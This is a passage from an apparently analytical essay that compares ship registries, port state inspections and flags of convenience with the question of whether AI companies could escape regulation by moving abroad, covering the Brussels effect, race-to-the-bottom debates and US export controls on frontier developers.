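But the 7 percent yardstick is generous. Only about 4 percent of all inspections in these three years ended in a detention, so Panama reached the White List with a detention rate well above the average. The annual report calls flags below the White List limit significantly better than average, which is true only if the average is taken to be 7 percent. With a yardstick of 4 percent, the Marshall Islands would stay on the White List, Liberia would drop to the Grey List and Panama to the Black List. A place on the White List shows that a flag's ships meet a minimum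 standard, which is less than shipowners' associations tend to suggest when they cite it.

The formula also does not account for the kinds of ships a flag attracts. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 percent of inspections and gas carriers in 1.4 percent. A registry full of old cargo ships will look worse than one full of new gas carriers, even if both supervise their ships equally well. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method for rating flags in July 2027.

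The lists still give registries a reason to improve. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the White List and has been through an IMO audit, and low-risk ships get fewer inspections. An owner can save time in port by choosing a flag with a better record, and a registry can use its record to win customers. This works against the incentive to attract ships by skimping on inspections.

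### What inspectors found in 2025

Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections on about 14,500 ships in 2025. They found at least one deficiency in 60 percent of inspections and detained the ship in 4.18 percent (688 detentions). Members banned 19 ships, up from 15 the year before. Fire safety accounted for about a sixth of all deficiencies, more than any other category.

The detention rate rose from 2.99 percent in 2019 to 4.03 percent in 2024. The annual report treats the increase since the pandemic as a possible sign of falling standards. But the rate was already about 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, so 2019 may be an unusually low baseline. A higher rate can also mean that inspectors have become stricter or better at choosing which ships to board. The Paris MoU found no particular type of defect behind the rise.

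The figures by flag support the distinction between respectable open registries and bad ones. The ten flags on the Black List had about 5 percent of inspections from 2023 to 2025 and about 20 percent of detentions. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had 35 percent of inspections and 39 percent of detentions, so they had slightly more detentions per inspection than average. Because they have so many ships, they accounted for about twice as many detentions as the Black List. A government that shut out only the worst flags would miss most of the ships that inspectors consider unfit to sail.

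Good paperwork is also a poor guide to a ship's condition. In late 2025 inspectors paid special attention to ballast water, which can carry species from one sea to another. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that most ships had the right plans and certificates, but that the equipment often did not work properly or the crew did not know the procedures.

Authorities in Asia and the Pacific carry out more inspections and get similar results. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports 35,546 inspections and a detention rate of 3.53 percent. Inspectors reached about 66 percent of the ships operating in the region, so even a large and active system leaves about a third of ships unchecked in a given year.

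### Evidence that inspections make ships safer

Detentions show that inspectors find bad ships, but not that ships become safer as a result. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined what happened to ships after an inspection, using 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration between 1996 and 2001, including 874 repeat inspections. Using a statistical model for counts, it estimated that ships had 63 percent fewer reported deficiencies at the next inspection.

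Owners' repairs may explain some of this large improvement, but the real effect of an inspection on a typical ship is probably smaller than 63 percent. There was no comparison group of similar ships that inspectors had left alone. Inspectors tend to choose ships that look bad, and a ship caught at its worst will probably look better next time in any case. Owners may also learn what Swedish inspectors check and fix only that. The worst ships might not return to Sweden, and would then be missing from the repeat inspections.

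Deficiencies also matter less than accidents. Franses and Knapp (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes*, combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with accident records from three sources over six years. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether inspections changed a ship's chance of an accident. They could measure an effect for very serious accidents, which include the loss of a ship, but not for serious or less serious ones.

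A reduction in the worst accidents would be valuable even if inspections did nothing about minor ones. The result also fits how inspectors work, since they concentrate on defects that could sink a ship or set it on fire. The lack of a measurable effect on other accidents may mean that inspections do not prevent them, or that the data are too poor to show that they do. Inspectors choose riskier ships, which makes inspected ships look more accident-prone and can hide a real benefit.

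Mejia and colleagues give three reasons why the effect of inspections on accidents is difficult to measure. Accident data are often poor, it is hard to link the cause of an accident to a defect in an earlier inspection report, and nobody can observe the accidents that an inspection prevented. They still credit port inspections with a major role in the general decline of shipping accidents. That is plausible, but ships, navigation equipment and international rules also changed over the same period, and Mejia and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes from those of inspections.

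Their own data, from 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2009, suggest another problem with inspection records, which may partly reflect what each country's inspectors look for. Safety and fire equipment accounted for 31.8 percent of the deficiencies that Australian inspectors recorded, but only 13.6 percent of those that Indian inspectors recorded. Most of this gap disappeared in a model that took account of ship type, age and flag, but a deficiency recorded in Australia was still about four percentage points more likely to involve safety or fire equipment.

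Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, the doctoral thesis behind the study with Franses, similarly found that regional differences in detentions came largely from the port states and how they treated deficiencies, not necessarily from the ships' age, size or flag. In 2023 the detention rate was above 4 percent in the Tokyo MoU and 0.61 percent in the Latin American group, according to TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper. Differences in ship safety are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

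### Whether inspectors choose the right ships

More than 70 percent of the ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection anywhere in the same year, according to research that TradeWinds reported. This may overstate the usual gaps in inspection, because the pandemic kept inspectors away from ships. Paris MoU inspections fell from about 17,900 in 2019 to 13,200 in 2020. A ship that had an accident in January would also count as uninspected even if inspectors had boarded it the previous December.

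The 70 percent figure also doesn't show whether uninspected ships were more likely to have an accident unless it is compared with data on ships that had none. If inspectors missed 70 percent of all ships in those years, inspected and uninspected ships were about equally likely to have an accident. If they missed only half, uninspected ships were more likely to have one, either because inspections work or because inspectors overlooked the riskiest ships.

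The same researchers, Knapp and a colleague, produced stronger evidence about which ships to inspect by analyzing 790,000 inspections, 50,000 incidents and more than 130,000 ships to find out what predicts a serious accident. The best indicators included a ship's size, its age and how long its real owner had been in business. They estimated that better risk models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Knapp told TradeWinds that flags are "not an important factor" in choosing which ships to inspect to prevent accidents.

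This weakens the argument that flags of convenience make shipping dangerous. If two ships are the same size and age and have equally experienced owners, it may matter little that one flies Liberia's flag and the other Norway's. Some flags are still worse than others. Ships with Cameroon's flag are plainly in worse condition than most, but the records include so few of them that avoiding them would prevent only a small share of the world's accidents.

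Knapp also thinks that port authorities put too much weight on earlier detentions. But a 2018 study by the Nordic Association of Marine Insurers found that ships under 10,000 gross tons were seven to nine times more likely to be total losses if a port had detained them in the previous three years. Both can be right, because past detentions can identify some dangerous ships but miss the many that no port has detained. The insurers' result also suggests that a detention often fails to fix the underlying problem, since an owner who has to repair a fire door may go on neglecting the engine.

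### Owners who change flags or routes

Because a bad flag brings more inspections, an owner can try to avoid them by changing the ship's flag ("flag-hopping") or its classification society ("class-hopping"). Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, tested this with six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships, using a model that estimates the chances of both changes together. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and class, and ships that had changed before were more likely to do so again.

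The pattern is what one would expect if owners were avoiding inspectors, but it does not prove this. Owners often sell old ships, and the new owner may choose a different flag for unrelated reasons. A registry that wants a good record may also expel a bad ship, forcing its owner to find another flag. The change would then suggest that the first registry was doing its job. The study is still the best evidence here that inspections affect which flag an owner chooses.

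Port authorities can partly counter flag-hopping because they can still trace a ship's history after it changes flag. Most trading ships have an IMO number, which stays the same for life even if the ship's name, owner or flag changes. Inspectors can use it to find earlier detentions, which are included in the ship's risk profile along with its age and type. A new flag can improve one part of the profile but leaves most of it unchanged.

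An owner can also keep the flag and send the ship to a region with less strict inspections. Knapp warned in TradeWinds that some of the highest-risk ships end up in the Indian Ocean because stricter regions such as Europe and the United States force them out. Mejia and colleagues found that the detention rate around the Indian Ocean rose from 5.6 percent in 2002 to 10 percent in 2008, which fits Knapp's account but could also mean that inspectors became stricter. If Knapp is right, some of the improvement in European ports came from shifting risk to sailors and coasts elsewhere.

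### The shadow fleet and false flags

Port inspectors have no power over ships that never enter their ports. The Paris MoU's annual report warns of substandard ships that escape inspection because they pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Many belong to the shadow fleet, the ships that carry oil and other goods in defiance of sanctions on countries such as Russia and Iran. The fleet grew to more than 2,100 vessels in the first quarter of 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*.

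A ban from European ports does not punish the owner of a tanker that takes Russian oil to buyers outside Europe. Inspection works on owners who want to use the port, and these owners have given up that trade. Most of them do not meet two of the tests for regulatory arbitrage, because they changed flags to avoid sanctions rather than safety rules, and they no longer serve the stricter market. They still endanger European coasts, because an old tanker can spill its oil while passing.

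Many of these ships fly false flags, meaning they claim a registration that the state never granted or no longer recognizes. Unlike a flag of convenience, a false flag leaves no government responsible for the ship. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, when about 73 ships were fraudulently using its flag, according to S&P Global's *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance* (2025).

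The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew to 470 by the end of 2025 and 587 by November 2026. Nearly 40 countries have complained that ships are using their flags without permission. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) describes how some fraudsters set up websites that imitate a real registry and issue forged certificates. Others sell the flags of countries that have no international registry.

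Windward, a maritime data company, identified 22 fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026 and tracked 275 tankers using them. About 90 percent of these tankers were under Western sanctions, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Iranian oil appears to account for much of the use of false flags. Windward counted about 430 tankers in the Iranian trade, 62 percent of which had false flags.

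Among ships carrying Russian fuel, by contrast, false flags have become less common. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing from a research group that tracks fossil fuel trade, counts 101 shadow vessels with false flags in October 2025 and 45 by the end of June 2026. It attributes the fall to governments that detained such ships. A false flag exposes a ship legally, because the law of the sea allows a warship to board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. On December 1, 2026, an EU naval force used this power to board the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

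According to CREA, ships in the Russian shadow fleet used open registries until Western governments pressured those registries. Barbados and Palau removed all the sanctioned shadow vessels from their registers, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds after May 2025. Many ships turned to false flags, then moved to Russia's own register when governments began to detain falsely flagged ships. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined the Russian register, 87 percent of them already under sanctions.

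The open registries gave in to outside pressure because they depend on other countries accepting their flags. Russia had a direct interest in keeping the ships at sea, so the same pressure had little effect on it. The Russian flag also restored the legal protection the ships had lost by flying a false flag. Outside pressure can therefore reform a registry that sells its flag as a business, but it is much weaker against a government that wants the activity to continue.

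A genuine flag did not guarantee that anyone would look after the ship. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas on board and drifted for more than a month. Russia mounted no salvage operation, according to CREA, and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the wreck.

### The IMO's guidelines on registration

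Port inspectors cannot solve these problems alone, so governments are again focusing on the registries. Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations* notes that no binding international framework governs how countries register ships. The IMO's legal committee began work on voluntary guidelines in 2025 and approved them in April 2026, ahead of its 2027 target.

IMO's *Guidelines on the registration of ships* (2026) advises registries to verify a ship's IMO number and its owners' identities, and to check the ship and the people behind it against sanctions lists. Before granting permanent registration, a registry should ask for proof that the previous registry has removed the ship. It should also offer an online tool that lets port inspectors check whether a certificate is genuine. To discourage flag-hopping, the guidelines recommend that registries record why they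 removed a ship and share that information with other registries. They also suggest that registries more closely monitor, or remove, ships that ports repeatedly detain.

These measures would help an honest registry that lacks experience, and online checks would make forged certificates easier to detect. They would do less to stop people who run fake registries, who have no reason to follow the guidelines. UNCTAD reports that the IMO's legal committee has separately started to review what more it could do about substandard ships and other unlawful operations, with Germany coordinating the work.

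The IMO's guidelines also leave each country free to decide which ships it accepts. They recommend checks against the UN's sanctions list and "relevant national sanctions lists", but most of the restrictions on Russia's shadow fleet come from the EU, Britain and the United States. Russia could verify every tanker's identity and ownership as the guidelines advise and still register all of them.

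## What models of firms and regulators predict

Shipping has a century of records on owners who changed flags and port authorities that resisted. The record for AI is far shorter, so several researchers have modeled what companies and governments would gain from each move. These models help identify when an AI company would want to escape regulation, but they cannot establish whether any has done so.

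### A game between one government and one company

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which a government and a company respond to each other. The simplest version has only one government and treats other countries' rules as fixed.

The government moves first by deciding whether to regulate a new technology. If it does, it usually begins with rules for conduct inside its borders, where it has police, inspectors and information. Enforcing a law abroad costs more, and most rules work well enough without foreign enforcement.

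The company then chooses whether to comply or evade. Lancieri and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage "evasion", meaning that a company moves an activity to a country with lighter rules but still hopes to supply customers in the first country. Evasion is difficult for bulky goods such as cars, which customs officers can seize at the border, and easier for services delivered over the internet. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where the copyright doctrine of fair use protected the scanning. Europeans could use the service, but the copying that might have broken European law took place outside Europe.

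In the third step the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. American and European competition authorities now prosecute cartels formed abroad if the cartels raise prices at home. In 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe. The act requires American companies to hand over data covered by a warrant wherever they store it. A company can leave a country's market if it can't accept the extended law or get around it.

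Within a single country, the game can end in four ways:

1. No regulation. The government sees little harm in the technology, or expects that policing evasion would cost more than it gained.
2. Compliance. Companies adapt their products because evasion is too expensive or because they expect the government to block it.
3. A mixture. Some companies comply and others evade, and the government puts up with products that break its rules.
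4. Withdrawal. Companies give up the market.

Companies can anticipate the third step, so they have little reason to move to escape a rule that will later apply to them anyway. This is one reason Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare", even among firms that sell digital goods. Shipowners had less to fear, because other governments could not extend their rules to foreign ships on the high seas and took decades to organize inspections in port.

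The game has no numbers, and its four outcomes cover almost anything a company might do, so it is more useful for classifying cases than for predicting how common each kind will be. Lancieri and colleagues give examples to support their view that evasion is rare, but no count of cases.

### What changes when governments compete

Regulators do worse in the game when other governments can respond. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the savings with its new host through jobs, exports or taxes, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light. Ireland presented itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the EU, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. The host collects the income while much of the harm occurs elsewhere, as with Liberia and its ship registry.

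Governments also compete over the technology itself. If several extend their laws abroad, a company may face conflicting duties that it cannot escape by moving. It then has to pay more lawyers and build separate versions of its product, and it loses some of the savings from selling one version worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues argue that the result depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from scale.

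| Global outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| International harmonization | Differences become costly, and governments agree to narrow them | Competition policy |
| Unilateral imposition, or the Brussels effect | Companies adopt one strict market's rules everywhere, and other governments do not object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
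| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect mostly fragmentation in AI regulation, which they call "strategic fragmentation" in a summary for the website ProMarket. They expect governments to insist on independence over chips and training data, but to cooperate where they gain more from a common market. This is mainly because governments treat AI as a national security matter and would accept worse models in exchange for control over them. Separate rules also do less damage to AI than to social media, since a chatbot is still useful if people in other countries use a different one. But because large models are expensive to train, they expect allies such as the United States and Europe to align some of their rules.

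Under this forecast, a flag of convenience would be less useful to an AI company. If every large market sets its own conditions, a developer based in the most permissive country still has to meet the conditions of each market it sells to. It can avoid only rules on activities that those conditions do not cover, such as training or internal deployment.

Developers may already be based in the permissive country. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI rescinded several safety measures, and Lancieri and colleagues interpret it as a possible invitation to companies to move to the United States. Panama and Liberia had few shipowners of their own and had to attract foreign ones. A developer in San Francisco can benefit from lighter federal rules without moving, although California's rules still apply.

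### When moving pays

The company's side of the game comes down to a comparison of what it saves by moving and what it risks. Moving pays when

T·s > c + q·T·m

The yearly saving from lighter rules is s, and T is the number of years the company considers. The one-time cost of moving is c. The yearly profit from the stricter market is m, and q is the chance that the move will cost the company that market. The formula assumes that a company shut out of the market loses it for the whole period. Rearranging it gives the highest risk worth taking:

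q < (T·s − c) / (T·m)

The shipping example uses SeaLand's saving of up to $3.5 million a year on each foreign-flagged vessel. The other figures are invented: changing the flag costs $100,000, the stricter market yields $5 million in yearly profit, and the period is one year. The owner would gain $3.4 million after the cost of reflagging but could lose $5 million, so reflagging is profitable on average if the chance of losing the market is below 68 percent.

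The actual risk is usually far below that. Paris MoU members banned only about 0.13 percent of the ships they inspected in 2025, and none solely for flying a foreign flag. But for a ship in the reserved trade between American ports, the risk is 100 percent. The formula then predicts that the owner will keep the American flag, which fits SeaLand's decision to keep part of its fleet under it.

In an example with invented figures, an AI developer earns $5 billion a year in profit in the stricter market. Moving to a jurisdiction with lighter rules would cost $200 million and save $50 million a year, for a net saving of $50 million over five years. The move would also put $25 billion of profit at risk over that period, so it pays only if the chance of losing the market is below 0.2 percent.

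Even this result depends on a regulator willing to act. If governments shut out AI developers as rarely as European ports ban ships, the move would still yield an expected gain, but only about $17 million over five years. A regulator watching a handful of frontier developers is likely to be more attentive than a port that receives thousands of ships. But it may also be more reluctant to shut a developer out, because its residents and businesses would lose the product.

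Other assumptions can change the answer much more:

| Change to the illustrative AI case | Highest risk at which moving pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Moving is free | 1% |
| The penalty is a single fine of $1.4 billion, not exclusion | 3.6% |
| Lighter rules save $1 billion a year | 19.2% |
| The stricter market yields only $50 million a year | 20% |

The fine in the table is calculated by applying the EU AI Act's maximum rate for the most serious breaches, 7 percent, to a hypothetical yearly revenue of $20 billion. A company that plans less than four years ahead would not recover the cost of moving even if it faced no risk.

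The saving is the hardest figure to estimate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Saving €400,000 would not justify a $200 million move, but 17 percent of a $3 billion development budget is $510 million a year, which could justify the move at a risk of about 9 percent. That percentage is likely too high for the largest models, because testing and documentation costs probably do not grow in proportion to the cost of training.

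Moving saves a company money only on duties that no longer apply after the move. If a law applies to every model sold in a country, a developer that moves and keeps selling there saves nothing, so moving is unprofitable at any level of risk. If the law covers only models trained in the country, the developer can avoid it by training elsewhere, which does not by itself put sales at risk. A legislature's choice between these two designs can therefore matter more than any of the dollar amounts.

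Developers that earn little in the stricter market have the least to lose. A company that publishes its model weights for free may have few sales there that a regulator could threaten. The formula supports Nussbaum's warning about small operators with copied models more than it supports the fear that the largest companies will leave.

### The Brussels effect and the California effect

A company with a lot to lose may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which is the opposite of taking a flag of convenience. This is the Brussels effect, and its American counterpart is the California effect. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Josephson traces the idea to political scientist David Vogel's work on car emissions. In 1970 Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. In 1990 it raised the national limits to California's level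 and again let California set stricter ones. Four years later, twelve eastern states asked to adopt the newer California standards.

In that case governments copied a strict law. Companies can also extend a strict law's reach without new legislation. For example, some companies put California's cancer warnings on products they sell in other states because using one label costs less than using two.

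Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, gives five conditions for companies to behave this way. The first is a large market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU's share of the world AI market at at least 15 percent, with other estimates at 20 to 22 percent. That is probably enough to keep most large companies from leaving. But the AI Act's strictest product rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, which the European Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market.

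Bradford's next two conditions are the capacity to enforce rules and the political will to make them strict. The EU has experienced regulators, but its political will has weakened. A law that took effect in July 2026 delayed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay gives companies less reason to adopt the EU's strict rules worldwide.

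The fourth condition is that companies cannot escape the rule by moving whatever it regulates. Josephson's examples of rules that fail this condition are those on hazardous waste, which producers can ship abroad, and on ships, which owners can register under flags of convenience. A rule on models trained in California would also fail, because companies could train them elsewhere. Google listed no data centers in the state in 2022 but had two in Nevada and one in Oregon. A rule on models sold in California would meet the condition, because companies could not escape it by moving the training.

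The last condition is that making separate versions must cost more than following the strict rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the split between versions to a fork in the development process. If a rule affects an early stage, such as the choice of training data, a company would need to train two models to keep separate versions, so it is more likely to offer the compliant model everywhere. If adding a filter or label at the end is enough, the company can make a European version cheaply.

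Josephson used the five conditions to estimate the chance that different California laws would spread:

- About 80 percent for safety duties on any model trained on Californians' personal data. Developers cannot reliably remove such data from text collected across the internet, and the choice of data comes early in development.
- About 20 percent for safety duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing. A developer could save a copy of the model before it reached the limit and sell that version in California. Josephson also found no public demand for such a rule.
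- About 80 percent for rules modeled on the EU's, partly because the two laws would reinforce each other.

These are one researcher's judgments, and part of the reasoning for the second is out of date. California has since shown the political will to use a computing threshold by passing SB 53. A half-trained model is also a poor substitute when customers want the best one available. The chance that a computing threshold affects models sold elsewhere now looks higher than 20 percent, although a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident may not require developers to change the model.

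Company disclosures give a first indication of whether the AI Act is influencing companies outside the EU. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of that group cited the Act. Of the companies citing it, 47 percent had their headquarters outside the EU, which amounts to fewer than 100 companies, or about 3 percent of the sample.

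Citing a law in a report also does not show that a company has changed its products. The Act covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, so some of these firms may only be acknowledging a law that already binds them. The foundation described the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

There is also evidence against the Brussels effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (The Brussels Times) reports that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by changing only their European services or making separate European versions. Mok (2025) argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the EU has less influence over AI than it had over online shopping and social media, because the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls and many countries want their own AI models. *The limited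 global impact of the EU AI Act* (Brookings) also predicts a smaller effect than European policymakers hoped for.

A weak Brussels effect would not mean that companies are escaping European rules. A developer that sells a compliant model in Europe and a different one in Brazil has complied with European law, and Brazilians get whatever protection their own government provides.

### The dispute over a race to the bottom

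In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies, and each one's concessions pressure the others. United Nations University warns that uncoordinated AI rules could lead to such a race. Industry groups use the same prediction to argue against strict rules. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* warns that capital and talent will leave the United States if it copies the EU's competition rules for digital markets. OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train models partly based on how clear the rules are and how easy they are to comply with.

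These groups benefit if governments believe them, and their evidence is weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a survey by the business network Tech Nation in which 43 percent of British founders said only that they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation also pointed to shortages of investment and skilled staff.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that regulation slows companies down much less than they claim. He cites Bradford's finding that Europe trails America in technology mainly because of its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. A British program that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. Abiri also points out that China regulates its AI companies. Its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot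 for about six months. This weakens the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but it also shows that rules can cause serious delays.

Abiri accepts that bad regulation can be expensive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and affected small banks most. Much of his evidence concerns innovation rather than relocation, and a rule that leads an industry to invent better products can still cause some of its companies to leave.

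Research on pollution rules is closer to the question, because factories can move to countries that let them pollute. Abiri relies on the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental rules prompt enough innovation to offset their cost. He cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies in support, though he notes that its finding applies only to strict but flexible rules. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which he also cites, is more relevant. It found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. If compliance costs barely affect a factory's ability to compete, they are unlikely to justify the expense of moving it.

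The opposite happens with hazardous waste. Bradford, whom Josephson quotes, reports that illegal shipments remain common because producers save money by sending waste to countries that do not enforce the rules. The formula would predict this difference, because waste costs less to move than a factory. AI has both kinds of asset. A data center is as fixed as a factory, but a trained model is a file that a company can copy to another country in hours.

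Company law is the classic example of governments competing over rules. An American company can incorporate in Delaware and operate somewhere else, and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether this competition harms or serves shareholders. But incorporating in Delaware mainly changes the rules that govern how a company's managers and shareholders deal with each other. A chemical plant in Ohio has to obey the same pollution limits wherever its owner is incorporated, so Delaware's popularity is weak evidence about whether companies move to escape safety rules.

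Economic models do not settle the dispute either. Abiri cites one that compares AI regulation in the United States, the EU, Britain, Russia and China. In it, minimal regulation is never best for consumers, and strict regulation is best when foreign competition is intense. But a race to the bottom is a prediction about what governments will do, and they do not always choose what is best for consumers.

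A government may also start a race before any company moves, by weakening its rules out of fear that one will. Lancieri and colleagues report that technology companies cited international competition over AI when they pressed California's governor to veto a safety bill in 2024. The governor vetoed it, but California passed another AI law, SB 53, the following year. In Europe, a high-level report on competitiveness called for changes to the AI Act in 2024, and the EU postponed the act's high-risk rules in 2026. The postponement is consistent with a race, but it does not prove that fear of losing companies was the cause.

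## Legal analysis and company statements on whether a frontier developer can leave

A threat to leave should worry a government only if the company could carry it out. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a frontier developer from moving abroad and probably would.

### Why leaving the United States would be hard

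Redwood considers a company that wants to free itself completely from the US government, perhaps because of political retaliation or strict safety rules. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because the government could use anything left behind as leverage.

The first obstacle is export control. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what needs a license to leave the country. Shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them, and the president can tighten the rules without asking Congress.

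A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers money and contracts. If the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company that left its chips behind would still need to deal with foreign landlords, suppliers and banks, so the law could apply to it. It is less clear whether an American company's own departure counts as a threat "from abroad", but Redwood notes that presidents have interpreted the phrase broadly.

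A company could also abandon its American assets and start again abroad. But frontier developers get most of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. The government could forbid these companies to serve the departed developer. It could also press chipmakers, which rely on American equipment and software, not to sell the developer replacement chips. Any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would also have to refuse the developer as a customer.

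A frontier developer also could not leave unnoticed, because it would need to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees, whereas smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand.

A shipowner who changes flags has none of these problems, because the ship keeps sailing with the same crew and cargo and only its papers and governing law change. Governments can restrict reflagging too, but the US government approved the wartime transfers to Panama. Redwood expects it to oppose an AI developer's departure, which Redwood compares to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada.

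### Whether Washington would act

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

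The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 26, the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions. By June 30, it had lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

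Anthropic was not trying to leave, so the order is only indirect evidence for Redwood's prediction, though it suggests that the political will exists. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this administration had loudly favored a hands-off policy on exports of AI models. The department had often used similar private letters to restrict chip sales to China, but none had been this broad.

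The legal basis was weaker. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

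These doubts matter more for model weights than for chips, because putting a chip on a plane is an export in the ordinary sense. Redwood assumes that taking intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but people who replied to the essay doubted that export controls cover weights. A January 2025 rule did extend controls to weights, but the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it. The US government would therefore probably need to issue a new order to stop a company from sending its weights abroad, and the company could send a copy before then.

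Another objection was that the administration has let Nvidia sell chips to China and has accepted new data centers in the Middle East, so it may care less about keeping AI at home than Redwood thinks. Redwood accepts this as weak evidence against its view, but replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and can be stopped later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. The reply is reasonable, although it depends on officials recognizing this difference at the time.

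### Gradual moves and moves to allies

A company might also leave slowly. Over two or three years, where companies install new chips matters more than where their current ones are. Redwood says it found no good estimates of where each frontier developer's computing is located. The Biden administration had required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States, but that rule has been rescinded. If the share of computing abroad grows, export controls on existing chips will do less to keep companies from leaving, and the US government will have to rely more on its influence over banks and chipmakers.

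Frontier developers currently have few places to go. In March 2026, AI policy writer Anton Leicht examined proposals to bring Anthropic to Europe. His *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* compares about a million Amazon chips due to come online for Anthropic with roughly 57,000 in Europe's entire public AI computing program. The comparison omits Europe's private data centers and treats different kinds of chips as equal, but the gap of more than 17 to 1 is large enough to allow for considerable error. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a move would have forced it to start over with new investors on a smaller stock exchange.

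Redwood expects the US government to block moves even to friendly countries, and to punish gradual departures too. Leicht is more optimistic about gradual expansion, but has a milder plan in mind, in which an American developer would put a sizable minority of its computing and business in allied democracies. The US government would be consulted and could set limits. The host countries would gain some influence over the company, but it would remain American and subject to American law.

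The June order may have weakened the long-term barrier. Fortune (2026) reported that European politicians called in response for computing capacity that no foreign government could switch off. A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Even so, Leicht told Axios that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

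Redwood's argument is strongest against a complete break with the United States, but regulatory arbitrage requires much less. A company could keep its American headquarters, banks and customers and move only the activity that a rule restricts, or it could move its legal seat and continue renting American data centers. Such a company would still be exposed to American pressure, as Redwood points out, but it may not mind if it only wants to avoid one expensive rule.

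### What developers said and did about Europe and California

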